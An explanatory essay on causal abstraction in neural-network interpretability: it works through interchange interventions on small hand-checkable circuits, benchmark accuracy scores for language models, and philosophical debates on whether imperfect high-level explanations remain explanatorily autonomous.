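# Does imperfect causal abstraction refute the autonomy of high-level explanations of neural networks?

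## What are causal abstraction and explanatory autonomy?

Causal abstraction is a relation between two models of the same system, one detailed and one simple. It holds when the simple model correctly predicts what the system does, both when it is left alone and when someone changes one of its parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm.

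In the philosophy of science, an explanation is autonomous if, given the facts it cites, further detail from a lower level makes no difference to the thing it explains. For example, economists explain prices without mentioning atoms, possibly because the atoms make no further difference to prices once the economic facts are fixed. A simple explanation of a neural network may or may not be autonomous from the network's internal arithmetic in the same way.

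Anyone with access to a neural network can read every number inside it and change any of them exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can do this with the weather, a brain or an economy. But these low-level facts alone explain very little to a person. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function and still have no useful explanation of what it did in a particular case. So researchers look for an algorithm, a short series of steps in terms that people understand, and then need a way to tell whether it is faithful to the network or merely sounds right.

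### Networks as causal models

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, called its activation. The unit computes this number by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight set during training, adding up the results and applying a simple function to the sum.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model. Its units are the variables, and the arithmetic just described is the rule for each. Input units have no units before them, so their rule is just a default value, and feeding the network an input replaces that default. Running the model means applying the rules in order, from the inputs forward, until every variable has a value.

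An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding the rule that normally determines it. Variables causally upstream keep their values, and those downstream follow their usual rules from the new value. Many philosophers think causation consists in facts about interventions: one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. On this view, a causal explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different.

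Researchers intervene on activations instead of only observing them because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Similarly, a statistical tool may decode "these two objects match" from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. If researchers change the activations and the output changes as predicted, they have evidence that the network does use it.

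### A circuit that compares relations

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a small example that is easy to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do this one, while pigeons and several other species have not shown that they can.

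The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two answers. As a causal model, it is a circuit with seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1. Write same(x, y) for the function that gives 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they differ. The inputs are A1, A2, A3 and A4, and the other rules are:

- B1 = same(A1, A2)
- B2 = same(A3, A4)
- C = same(B1, B2)

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If we intervene to hold B2 at 1, the inputs A3 and A4 no longer affect C, and C equals B1.

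Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a network, with weights chosen by hand, that does the same task. It has four input units x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit y. ReLU below is a standard function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer, with its units labelled u1 to u4, computes differences:

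- u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are equal, u1 and u2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1, and which one it is depends on which input was larger. The units u3 and u4 do the same for the other pair. Put d1 for u1 + u2 and d2 for u3 + u4, so that each of these sums is 1 for a mismatched pair and 0 for a matched one. The second hidden layer and the output then amount to

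y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2)).

When exactly one pair is mismatched, y is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. In the remaining cases it is 0. (The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus sign, and with those weights the network would go wrong whenever both pairs are mismatched.)

No unit in this network is labelled "the first pair matches", so somebody has to propose which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the circuit. The inputs correspond one to one. B1 corresponds to the pair u1 and u2, and counts as 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. B2 corresponds to u3 and u4 in the same way, and C counts as 1 if y is 0 or less. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

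### The condition for exact abstraction

Whether the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network, under this matching, comes down to one equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The symbols stand for the following.

- L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the circuit.
- i is an intervention on the low-level model, and L_i is that model with the intervention in force.
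- Run gives the complete list of values that a model's variables take once it has run.
- τ (tau) turns a list of low-level values into a list of high-level values, using the matching.
- ω (omega) turns a low-level intervention into the corresponding high-level one, and H_ω(i) is the high-level model with that intervention in force.

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result upward must give the same answer as translating the intervention upward and then applying it to the circuit. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes from the same starting point that must end at the same place. The abstraction is exact if the two results match for every intervention that ω covers.

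The most common intervention in practice is the interchange intervention, which runs a network on one input, the base, while setting part of its internal state to the value that part takes on another input, the source. For example, if the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, the intervention could set the part of the state that corresponds to B1 to its value on the source.

| Run | u1, u2 | u3, u4 | y | B1 | B2 | C |
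| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source input 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base input, with u1 and u2 from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the network still has the base input, but u1 and u2 have their source values, 0 and 1. Both sums are now 1, so y is 0, which τ maps to C = 1 on the left side of the equation. On the right side, ω maps the operation to "give the circuit the base input and set B1 to 0". B2 is 0 because the second pair is mismatched, and same(0, 0) is 1, so C is 1 on this side too.

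Neither input alone gives the answer 1, so ordinary runs of the network could not have shown this agreement. If u1 and u2 had played no role and the network had made the comparison elsewhere, the output would have stayed at 0.01 and the circuit's prediction would have been wrong.

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for B1, another 256 for B2, and 4,096 for setting both from separate sources. The network matches the high-level model in all of them, because everything after the first hidden layer depends on u1 to u4 only through the two sums, and each sum is 0 or 1 on every input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through a larger version with three shapes instead of binary values, which gives 81 inputs. They supply code that confirms the match there too, including in the roughly half a million cases with two sources.

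The same operation works on large language models, where many researchers call it activation patching. Millière and Buckner describe a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". A researcher can run the model on the Germany sentence but replace one component's activations with those from the France sentence. If the model then answers "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to name the capital.

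The phrase "every intervention that ω covers" excludes some changes to the network, because they have no counterpart in the circuit. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election in which 99 people vote after a campaign has run some of its advertisements. Their high-level model records only the vote totals of three groups of 33 and which side won. Running an advertisement makes sense in both models, but it is unclear what making one particular person vote yes would mean in a model that contains only groups. Overriding u1 alone, while u2 still follows its rule, likewise has no counterpart in the circuit.

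The comparison also covers only some values of the network's units. If we set u1 and u2 both to 5, which no binary input does, and give the network a matched second pair, the two units are equal, so a careless reading of the matching would make B1 equal to 1 and predict that C is 1. But d1 is 10 and y is 0.1, which counts as C = 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid such cases by limiting the comparison to internal states that the network reaches on actual inputs, or that interchange interventions built from those inputs can produce. An exact abstraction is therefore exact over a stated range of interventions, and could fail to be exact over a wider one.

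Unlike this network, networks that learn their weights from examples tend to spread each piece of information over many units that also carry other information. As a result, when researchers trained a network to compare pairs in this way, they could not find the circuit by assigning groups of units to B1 and B2. They found it by applying a translation before matching variables. A translation is a reversible re-description of a network's internal state, such as a rotation. The new variables are directions in the space of activations, and interventions on them change many units at once.

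### Three senses of "autonomy"

The idea of autonomy comes from philosophical work on the special sciences, meaning every science other than fundamental physics. Biology, psychology and economics each have their own vocabulary and generalisations, even though the things they study are made of physical matter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from the 1970s onward that such sciences are autonomous from physics. Philosophers have since disagreed about exactly what that means, and the term "autonomy" is used for at least three different claims.

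A science is methodologically autonomous if its practitioners can make progress without learning the science below it. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, observes that psychologists studying implicit bias aren't waiting for a theory of quantum gravity, and that the upheaval in physics that began in 1905 did not disrupt ecology or geology. Hardly anyone disputes this kind of autonomy, but it proves little by itself because it might reflect only the limits of human calculation. Ecologists may ignore quantum mechanics just because nobody can solve its equations for a herd of wildebeest. Likewise, someone could learn a good deal about a neural network by testing only its behaviour, but this would not show that its internal details are irrelevant.

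Metaphysical autonomy is a much stronger claim, that the lower-level facts don't settle the higher-level ones. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Money can be gold, paper or an entry in a computer, and the physical processes behind payments have very little in common. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, distinguishes two conclusions one might draw from such cases. The modest one is that economics has its own concepts and evidence, even though physics settles which economic laws hold. The ambitious one is that there are economic kinds and laws that physics does not settle. Loewer argues that Fodor is committed to the ambitious one, and finds it very implausible. Robertson illustrates metaphysical autonomy by imagining that God, having fixed every physical fact, could still choose the biological ones.

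This strong claim fails for a neural network, because the weights and the input determine every activation, and the matching then determines the value of every high-level variable.

The dispute about imperfect abstraction concerns explanatory autonomy, which lies between these two. It is compatible with the lower level determining everything. It requires that low-level detail, though it matters on its own, makes no difference to what one wants explained once the high-level variables are fixed. The philosopher James Woodward, who has done most to develop the idea, calls this conditional irrelevance. Woodward (2018), *Explanatory autonomy*, takes up the standard example of a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. Changing the shade from scarlet to green stops the pecking, but given that the target is red, it makes no difference whether it is scarlet or crimson. Robertson's example is a kettle.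 How fast the water molecules move affects whether the water boils, but given that the temperature is 100°C, one could exchange any two molecules and it would still boil.

Woodward's workshop comments, *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), give a plainer version. A theory is autonomous to the extent that it can explain its target phenomena without information from another theory. Psychology would be autonomous from neurobiology if psychologists could explain psychological phenomena without using facts about neurons. They could still grant that their generalisations would have been false if the brain had been sufficiently different.

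Woodward's notion also differs from Fodor's, which ties autonomy to the failure of reduction. If every psychological variable turned out to be identical to some neurobiological one, with corresponding laws, psychology would be reducible. It would then lose its autonomy on Fodor's account but trivially have it on Woodward's, since psychologists would never need neurobiological details to correct their explanations. An explanation of a network can therefore be autonomous in Woodward's sense even if everyone agrees that the network is nothing more than its arithmetic.

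In the hand-built network, B1 can be 0 in two ways. Either u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, or the reverse. Each is a realiser of B1 = 0, meaning one of the low-level states that count as the same high-level state. The two realisers record which of the two inputs was larger. The circuit omits this difference, which does not affect the output because the next layer uses only the sum of u1 and u2. So "the first pair is mismatched and the second is not" explains why the network answered as it did without leaving out anything that matters. But explaining why u2 is active, and not u1, requires knowing which input was larger.

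The equation for exact abstraction guarantees this result in general. Take two low-level interventions, i and j, that put the network into different states but correspond to the same high-level intervention, so that ω(i) = ω(j). Then

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j)).

Whatever distinguishes i from j makes no difference to any variable in the high-level model. So exact abstraction implies explanatory autonomy, at least for the outcomes the high-level model describes and the interventions ω covers.

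Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation for every intervention, so researchers usually settle for an approximate abstraction, whose results are close to the network's or usually the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that the circuit fits except on one mismatched pair, which puts the network into the state that normally goes with a match and leads it to give the wrong answer. The circuit predicts the right answer for that pair, so explaining the mistake requires looking inside the network. This raises the question of whether the high-level explanation loses its autonomy altogether, or can stand on its own and still need correction from lower-level details.

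## How is an imperfect fit measured, and how well do high-level models fit real networks?

Researchers can summarize an imperfect fit in a single number by reporting either the largest or the average disagreement between the high-level model and the network. Both numbers are useful, but neither measures autonomy.

### The largest disagreement

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest. They start with a distance between states of the high-level model, which is 0 for two identical states and positive for any others. For every intervention, they then compare the two routes that an exact abstraction requires to end at the same place. The distance between the models is the biggest gap they find:

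d(L, H) = the maximum, over all interventions i, of dist( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) )

Here dist is the distance between two high-level states, and the other symbols mean the same as before. (The full definition also involves choosing the best way to match background conditions between the models, but this is unnecessary when feeding in an input counts as an intervention, as it does here.) If d is at most some number α, H is an approximate abstraction of L to within α.

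Beckers and colleagues use a climate model as their running example. The low-level version has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points across the equatorial Pacific. The high-level version has one variable for the winds and one for the temperatures, and El Niño is one of the values of the temperature variable. The high-level version's predictions come close to the real outcomes without matching them, and Beckers and colleagues think high-level models in science are generally like this.

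They show that d is 0 exactly when the abstraction is exact. Since d is the largest of several non-negative distances, it can be 0 only if all of them are. Because dist is 0 only between identical states, the two routes then agree for every intervention.

The result depends on the choice of dist. A researcher who doesn't care about one of the variables can give it little or no weight, which reduces the distance between the same two models. A single bad intervention can also make d large. For example, someone could bring the average temperature of a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A model that contains only the average would predict the effects very badly, although ordinary heaters don't work that way. For such cases, Beckers and colleagues define variants that weight interventions by how likely they are, or that give the probability of an error above some threshold.

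### The average

Most work on neural networks uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions whose output the high-level model predicts correctly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it for one high-level variable V at a time. With N possible inputs there are N² ordered pairs of a base b and a source s, and the accuracy is

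(1 / N²) × the sum, over all b and s, of [ H's output on b with V from s = L's output on b with V's counterpart from s ]

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. In the high-level model, V takes the value that the model computes for the source. Large networks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers use a sample of pairs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat interchange intervention accuracy as one case of a general measure with three parts: a way to compare two high-level states, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarizes the results. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only the outputs and takes the average, while the worst-case distance takes the maximum.

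A model's average error can be well below its worst error. One of their examples amounts to comparing two models of addition. The detailed model adds two whole numbers and keeps the last digit of the sum, while the simpler one just adds the two last digits. Given 23 and 14, both produce 7. Given 27 and 15, the detailed model produces 2 and the simpler one produces 12. The outputs differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and otherwise they match. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the worst is 10.

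If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure only checks whether the two models give the same answers. With different inputs, it tests more. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two internal units compute 0.45x1 + 0.05x2 and 0.05x1 + 0.5x2, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. It is right on all four combinations of inputs. In the high-level model, each unit stands for one of the two inputs.

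An intervention on the base (false, true) can set the first unit to 0.45, its value on the source (true, false), while the other unit stays at 0.5. The high-level model then has two trues, so it predicts "true", but the units add up to only 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Of the 32 possible interchange interventions, 6 fail in this way, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that the higher this accuracy is, the more license we have to reason about the high-level model instead of the network. This isn't true in general if "license" means that we can ignore the low-level detail.

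### Two faulty circuits

Two invented examples are small enough to check by hand. In each, a faulty version of the circuit that compares relations stands in for the network, and the high-level model is still the original circuit, with B1 = same(A1, A2), B2 = same(A3, A4) and C = same(B1, B2). In both faulty circuits, B1 works normally and the fault involves the second pair of inputs.

- Circuit 1 has an internal state for B2 that is either "same" or "different". It is correct except on the pair (0, 1), where it is "same". Everything downstream is normal.
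- Circuit 2 has one internal state for the pair (0, 0), another for (1, 1), and a third for the two mismatched pairs. The states for (0, 0) and (1, 1) both count as B2 = 1, so they are two realisers of the same value. The output is correct except when B1 is 0 and the second pair is (1, 1). It is then 1 and should be 0.

Each entry in the table below gives the output when B1 is 0, then the output when B1 is 1. Bold marks the errors.

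| Second pair | Original circuit | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | **1**, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | **0**, **1** | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Circuit 1 gives the wrong answer on the 4 inputs whose second pair is (0, 1), so its output accuracy is 12 out of 16, or 75%. An interchange intervention on B2 fails whenever the source has (0, 1) as its second pair. Four of the 16 sources do, and each can be combined with any of the 16 bases, so 64 of the 256 interventions fail and the interchange accuracy is also 75%.

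Circuit 2 is wrong only on 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 1, so its output accuracy is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. An interchange intervention on B2 fails when the base is one of the 8 inputs with a mismatched first pair and the source is one of the 4 inputs with (1, 1) as the second pair. That makes 32 failures out of 256 base-source pairs, so the interchange accuracy is also 87.5%. Intervening on B1 instead gives the same scores for both circuits.

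The worst-case distance doesn't distinguish the two circuits. If dist is 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they differ, both circuits have a worst-case distance of 1, the largest possible value.

We can repair the high-level model of circuit 1 by changing one row of B2's table so that (0, 1) gives 1. The repaired model matches circuit 1 on every input and every interchange intervention. It has the same variables as before and does not describe internal states. The original model therefore had a rule error, meaning that its variables were well chosen but the rule relating them was wrong.

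No new rule will do the same for circuit 2. As the table shows, the second pair can affect its output in three different ways, but B2 has only two values. When B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, any rule for C must give the same answer for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it will be wrong for one of them. To predict the output, we need to know which realiser is present. We can confirm that the realiser, not the inputs A3 and A4, is responsible by giving circuit 2 the input 0, 1, 0, 0 and overriding its state for the second pair with the state for (1, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, although A3 and A4 are both still 0. This is a grain error, in which the high-level model groups together low-level states that behave differently, so repairing it means changing the variables.

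Circuit 1 satisfies conditional irrelevance and circuit 2 does not, yet circuit 2 has the better fit score. In circuit 1, once we know B1 and B2, nothing else about the internal state affects C, and the high-level model was simply wrong about when B2 is 1. A fit score depends on how often the high-level model is wrong, while autonomy depends on whether it is wrong because it leaves out low-level detail that matters.

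### A partial fit in BERT

Early work on trained networks already assumed that the fit would be imperfect. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from Google, on a task about the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct answers come from an algorithm that compares matching phrases, such as the two subjects or the two objects, and combines the results step by step up a tree, so this algorithm was the obvious high-level model to try. After training, BERT answered 88% of new examples correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

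The researchers tested one step of the algorithm at a time. They took 1,000 examples that the network got right and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs. Instead of averaging the results, they looked for the largest set of examples in which any two members could exchange internal states, in both directions, with the outcome the algorithm predicts. The set also had to include at least one exchange that changed the answer, because otherwise a set on which the interventions do nothing could count as a success.

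For almost every step, the set they found for BERT covered a significant share of the 1,000 examples. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. They concluded that BERT partially follows the algorithm, and that their account of its internal workings holds only on those sets. This is weaker than it may sound, because they searched for a separate set for each step and did not identify a set of examples on which the whole tree fits at once.

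### The benchmark scores

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), makes such results comparable by fixing the tasks, the high-level models and the pairs of inputs. Distributed alignment search was the best method overall. It learns a translation, here a rotation of the activations at one place in the network, and exchanges the values along only some of the rotated directions between the two inputs. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the rotation so that the network's output matches the high-level prediction as often as possible.

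Two of the tasks are multiple-choice, one about the colours of objects and the other about school science. For both, the high-level model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Another task asks for facts about cities. In the addition task, the high-level model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the last digits add up to 10 or more. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

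The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, in per cent, at the layer where distributed alignment search did best.

| Task and variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour questions: position of the answer | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| Colour questions: answer letter | 97 | 100 | 95 |
| Science questions: position of the answer | 88 | 84 | – |
| Science questions: answer letter | 94 | 99 | – |
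| Cities: continent | 85 | 83 | – |
| Cities: country | 67 | 64 | – |
| Cities: language | 70 | 70 | – |
| Addition: carry | 35 | 65 | – |

The multiple-choice model fits well at its best layer, though its accuracy for the position of the answer averages 74% to 78% across layers. The carry model fits badly. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's result as no better than chance and Llama's as showing only faint signs of success, even though Llama answered 96% of the addition problems correctly. They suggest that these networks may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

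We shouldn't compare these scores across tasks without knowing how often an intervention should change the answer. For the cities, half of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention with no effect would score about 50%. For the carry, about a quarter should leave it unchanged, so an intervention with no effect would score about 25%. The 65% for the carry in Llama is therefore about 40 points above its baseline, while the 70% for language is only about 20 points above its own.

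Later work has raised some of the scores, but not the carry's. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition in which one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. For Llama, the best scores rose to 89% for continent and 79% for both country and language, while the carry stayed at 65%. They also warn that very flexible non-linear methods can find a variable that the network doesn't have, because the method may learn to compute that variable itself. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tried another way of dividing up the activations. This method did better than distributed alignment search on continents and came within two points of it on the remaining tasks for Llama.

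As of November 2026, the carry is still a problem case. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that Llama solves over 99% of the paper's addition problems, but finds that rotations cannot align the network with the carry variable. The paper also describes features that appear to support a causal abstraction but work through spurious pathways, and finds them in two tasks, including the carry task. However, in *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained a small network to add four-digit binary numbers and located its carries accurately. All these networks are small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the results are not direct evidence about those models.

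### Which inputs fail

Mueller and colleagues discard every example in which the network gets the base or source input wrong, so their low scores cannot come from the network's ordinary mistakes. Llama answers every addition problem in the test correctly, but even at the best layer, the carry model mispredicts the outcome of about a third of the interventions.

Discarding the inputs a circuit gets wrong can also hide a fault. For circuit 1, this would remove the 4 inputs whose second pair is (0, 1), and the circuit would score 100% although its rule for B2 is still wrong. Circuit 2 would lose 2 inputs and score 184 out of 196, or 94%. Its grain error still lowers the score because the state for (1, 1) also occurs on inputs that circuit 2 gets right, and transferring that state to other inputs causes errors. With this filter the scores do rank the two circuits correctly, but 94% would look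 like a very good fit to anyone who didn't know about the fault.

The accuracy also depends only on the final output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that it ignores the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and the causal links between them, except as they affect that output. Two different algorithms that predict the same outputs for the tested interventions get the same score. Chang and colleagues note that high accuracy supports a proposed match on the pairs tested, but doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction.

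An average also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or follow a pattern. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) investigated this by adapting the 2021 search for sets of mutually exchangeable inputs. They require only 98% of the pairs in a set to work in both directions, then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the set.

They first trained a small language model, GPT-2, to evaluate a formula of the form "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half of the time, and it was right 99.7% of the time. At one location in the network, the variable for the final answer had an interchange accuracy of about 78%. This fairly high score came from a location that represents a different variable, R. The exchanges worked among inputs where "P and Q" was false, and among inputs where it was true, but often failed between the two groups, as we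 would expect if the location held R rather than a noisy copy of the answer. If it held R exactly, and P, Q and R were independent, the score would be 13 out of 16, or 81%.

For the language spoken in a city, they used a version of distributed alignment search that also tries to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. Its accuracy in Llama on new examples was only 14.3%. (The benchmark's 70% for the same variable in the same model came from a different search method and a different mix of interventions.) When both cities were English-speaking, or both Spanish-speaking, the accuracy was about 98%. But this is weak evidence of a good fit, because exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so an intervention with no effect would pass too. This is why the BERT study required at least one exchange that changed the answer.

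Their third experiment gives a more convincing example of a model that fits in one region and fails in another. Gemma-2 received ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?", and answered correctly more than 98% of the time. The high-level model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that statement. Exchanges worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. They mostly worked when the relevant statement was among the first three or the last, and mostly failed for the six positions in between.

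Li and colleagues then tried to predict which new inputs the model would fit. When they selected inputs by position alone, interchange accuracy on the selected inputs was 90%, and 81% of pairs worked in both directions. When they used features of the network's internal activations instead, these figures rose to 98% and 97%. Position is a high-level fact, so the explanation can be restricted to positions near the ends of the list without mentioning the network's internals. But the activations carry further information about where the explanation holds. That information may also have a simple high-level description, but until someone finds one, the most accurate statement of when the explanation applies has to cite low-level detail.

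## How does the argument from low-level corrections run?

The case against autonomy depends on where the corrections to a high-level model come from. In its strongest form, it has three premises:

1. An explanation is autonomous only if, given the high-level facts it cites, low-level detail makes no further difference to what it explains.
2. The high-level model of a network gives wrong results on some inputs or under some interventions.
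3. Researchers can explain and remove these errors only by citing low-level detail.

The conclusion is that the high-level explanation is not autonomous.

An inaccurate high-level model threatens autonomy only if nobody can correct it in its own terms, so premise 3 matters most. If a street map puts a street in the wrong place, somebody can correct it by redrawing the street, without adding the chemistry of the asphalt.

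A defender could try to avoid the errors by applying the explanation only in cases where it works. This requires identifying those cases, and for Gemma-2 the most accurate method used the network's activations, which are low-level detail.

The argument is also harder to answer for neural networks than for herds of wildebeest, because the exact low-level model is the network itself, and a computer can run it. Whenever the high-level model makes a mistake about the network, we can correct it by running the network.

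### Corrective asymmetry

The idea behind premise 3 is what philosophers of biology call corrective asymmetry, which means that lower levels explain the exceptions to higher-level generalisations, and not the reverse. The philosopher William Wimsatt is one of its main sources. Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, argues that knowing the mechanism behind a regularity lets scientists explain why it holds and predict when it should fail. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, describes a matching habit among scientists, who look one level down before they look one level up when they cannot explain something at one level.

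His 2006 paper takes its main example from the early history of genetics. According to Gregor Mendel's rules, organisms carry hereditary factors, which we now call genes, in pairs. They pass on one of each pair, and different pairs separate independently. Suppose a plant received the factors A and B from one parent and their variants a and b from the other. If the pairs separate independently, each of the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab should appear in a quarter of its egg cells.

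In 1902 and 1903, Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that the factors are on chromosomes, the threadlike structures that a cell passes on when it divides. Organisms have many more heritable characters than chromosomes, so many factors must share a chromosome, and those factors should be inherited together. Boveri and Sutton soon added that chromosomes might exchange segments, which would sometimes separate these factors. So a hypothesis about the insides of cells predicted both exceptions to a rule about inheritance and the pattern of those exceptions.

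However, Wimsatt does not think higher-level explanations lose their standing as a result. The philosopher Lindley Darden had listed ten correspondences between factors and chromosomes, and Wimsatt points out that biologists could have known only three of them when Boveri and Sutton made their proposal. The other seven were predictions, and some used facts about factors to predict facts about chromosomes. For example, Mendel's independence rule implied that chromosomes from the two parents mix at random in egg and sperm cells, which by Wimsatt's account nobody could check until 1931. Wimsatt concludes that neither level is privileged as a source of knowledge. In the 1994 paper, Wimsatt also calls the habit of looking to lower levels for explanations contingent, and says scientists' suspicion of explanations at the same level or a higher one is often unjustified. Other philosophers have since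 argued that biologists can explain many exceptions within biology.

### Rosenberg on Mendel

Alex Rosenberg, another philosopher of biology, comes much closer to the argument's conclusion. *Reductionism Redux* (Rosenberg 1997) starts from the consensus at the time, which was that living things are nothing but physical systems, yet classical genetics, the theory that grew out of Mendel's work, still explains things in its own right. Supporters' usual example was meiosis, the cell division that produces egg and sperm cells. They held that the movement of chromosomes in meiosis best explains Mendel's rules, because a list of the molecules involved would include details that vary from case to case and miss what all cases of meiosis have in common.

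Rosenberg replies that molecular biology helps geneticists understand where Mendel's "laws" go wrong and which exceptions to expect. He compares classical genetics to Newtonian mechanics, which stays in textbooks because it is useful, even though it is seriously misleading. He argues that if classical genetics is only a useful device, it lacks the explanatory autonomy its supporters want it to have.

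Rosenberg also complains that no single kind of thing does what classical genetics says genes do. In the terms used here, that would be a grain error, because the theory puts things that behave differently under one heading. The exceptions to Mendel's rules need not be grain errors. Some are only rule errors, such as the exceptions to the independence rule, which geneticists repaired with one number for each pair of factors. This number, r, is the share of egg cells in which the factors from the two parents have recombined. In the plant above, the old combinations AB and ab then each make up (1 − r)/2 of the egg cells, and the new combinations Ab and aB each make up r/2. If r is 1/2, all four shares are a quarter, as Mendel expected. If r is 0.1, AB and ab make up 45% each, and Ab and aB make up 5% each.

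Geneticists can estimate r by counting offspring, without knowing anything about molecules. They used such frequencies to work out the order of genes along a chromosome decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. So although a lower-level hypothesis suggested this correction, the corrected rule mentions only factors and how often offspring inherit them together. Wimsatt notes that r changes with the temperature at which the egg or sperm cells form, but temperature isn't a molecular detail, and geneticists could add it to the rule too.

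This example supports corrective asymmetry as a claim about where corrections tend to come from, but not premise 3, which requires that nobody can state the correction without citing low-level detail.

### The dispute over connectionism

In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers had a similar argument about neural networks. Connectionists modelled the mind with such networks, while their rivals described thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules.

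Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) argues that symbolic accounts only approximate what a connectionist network does, and that an exact account has to describe the network's units and connections. He compares this to the way Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. In one example, a network answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network answers as if it were applying Ohm's law. Given an inconsistent question or too little time, it still produces an answer, but Ohm's law no longer describes its behavior. Explaining that answer requires describing how the units settle into a compromise between many small influences. On this view, the symbolic account is right within certain limits, and only the lower-level account explains why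 those limits are where they are.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took the contrary view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbolic system, because the two thoughts then have the same parts in a different arrangement. They argue that nothing about networks in general guarantees this pattern. A network that implements a symbolic system will show it, but in that case, they argue, the symbolic account is the psychological explanation and the network is merely the machinery that runs the system. The network's details would then matter to psychology no more than a computer's wiring matters to someone explaining what a program does.

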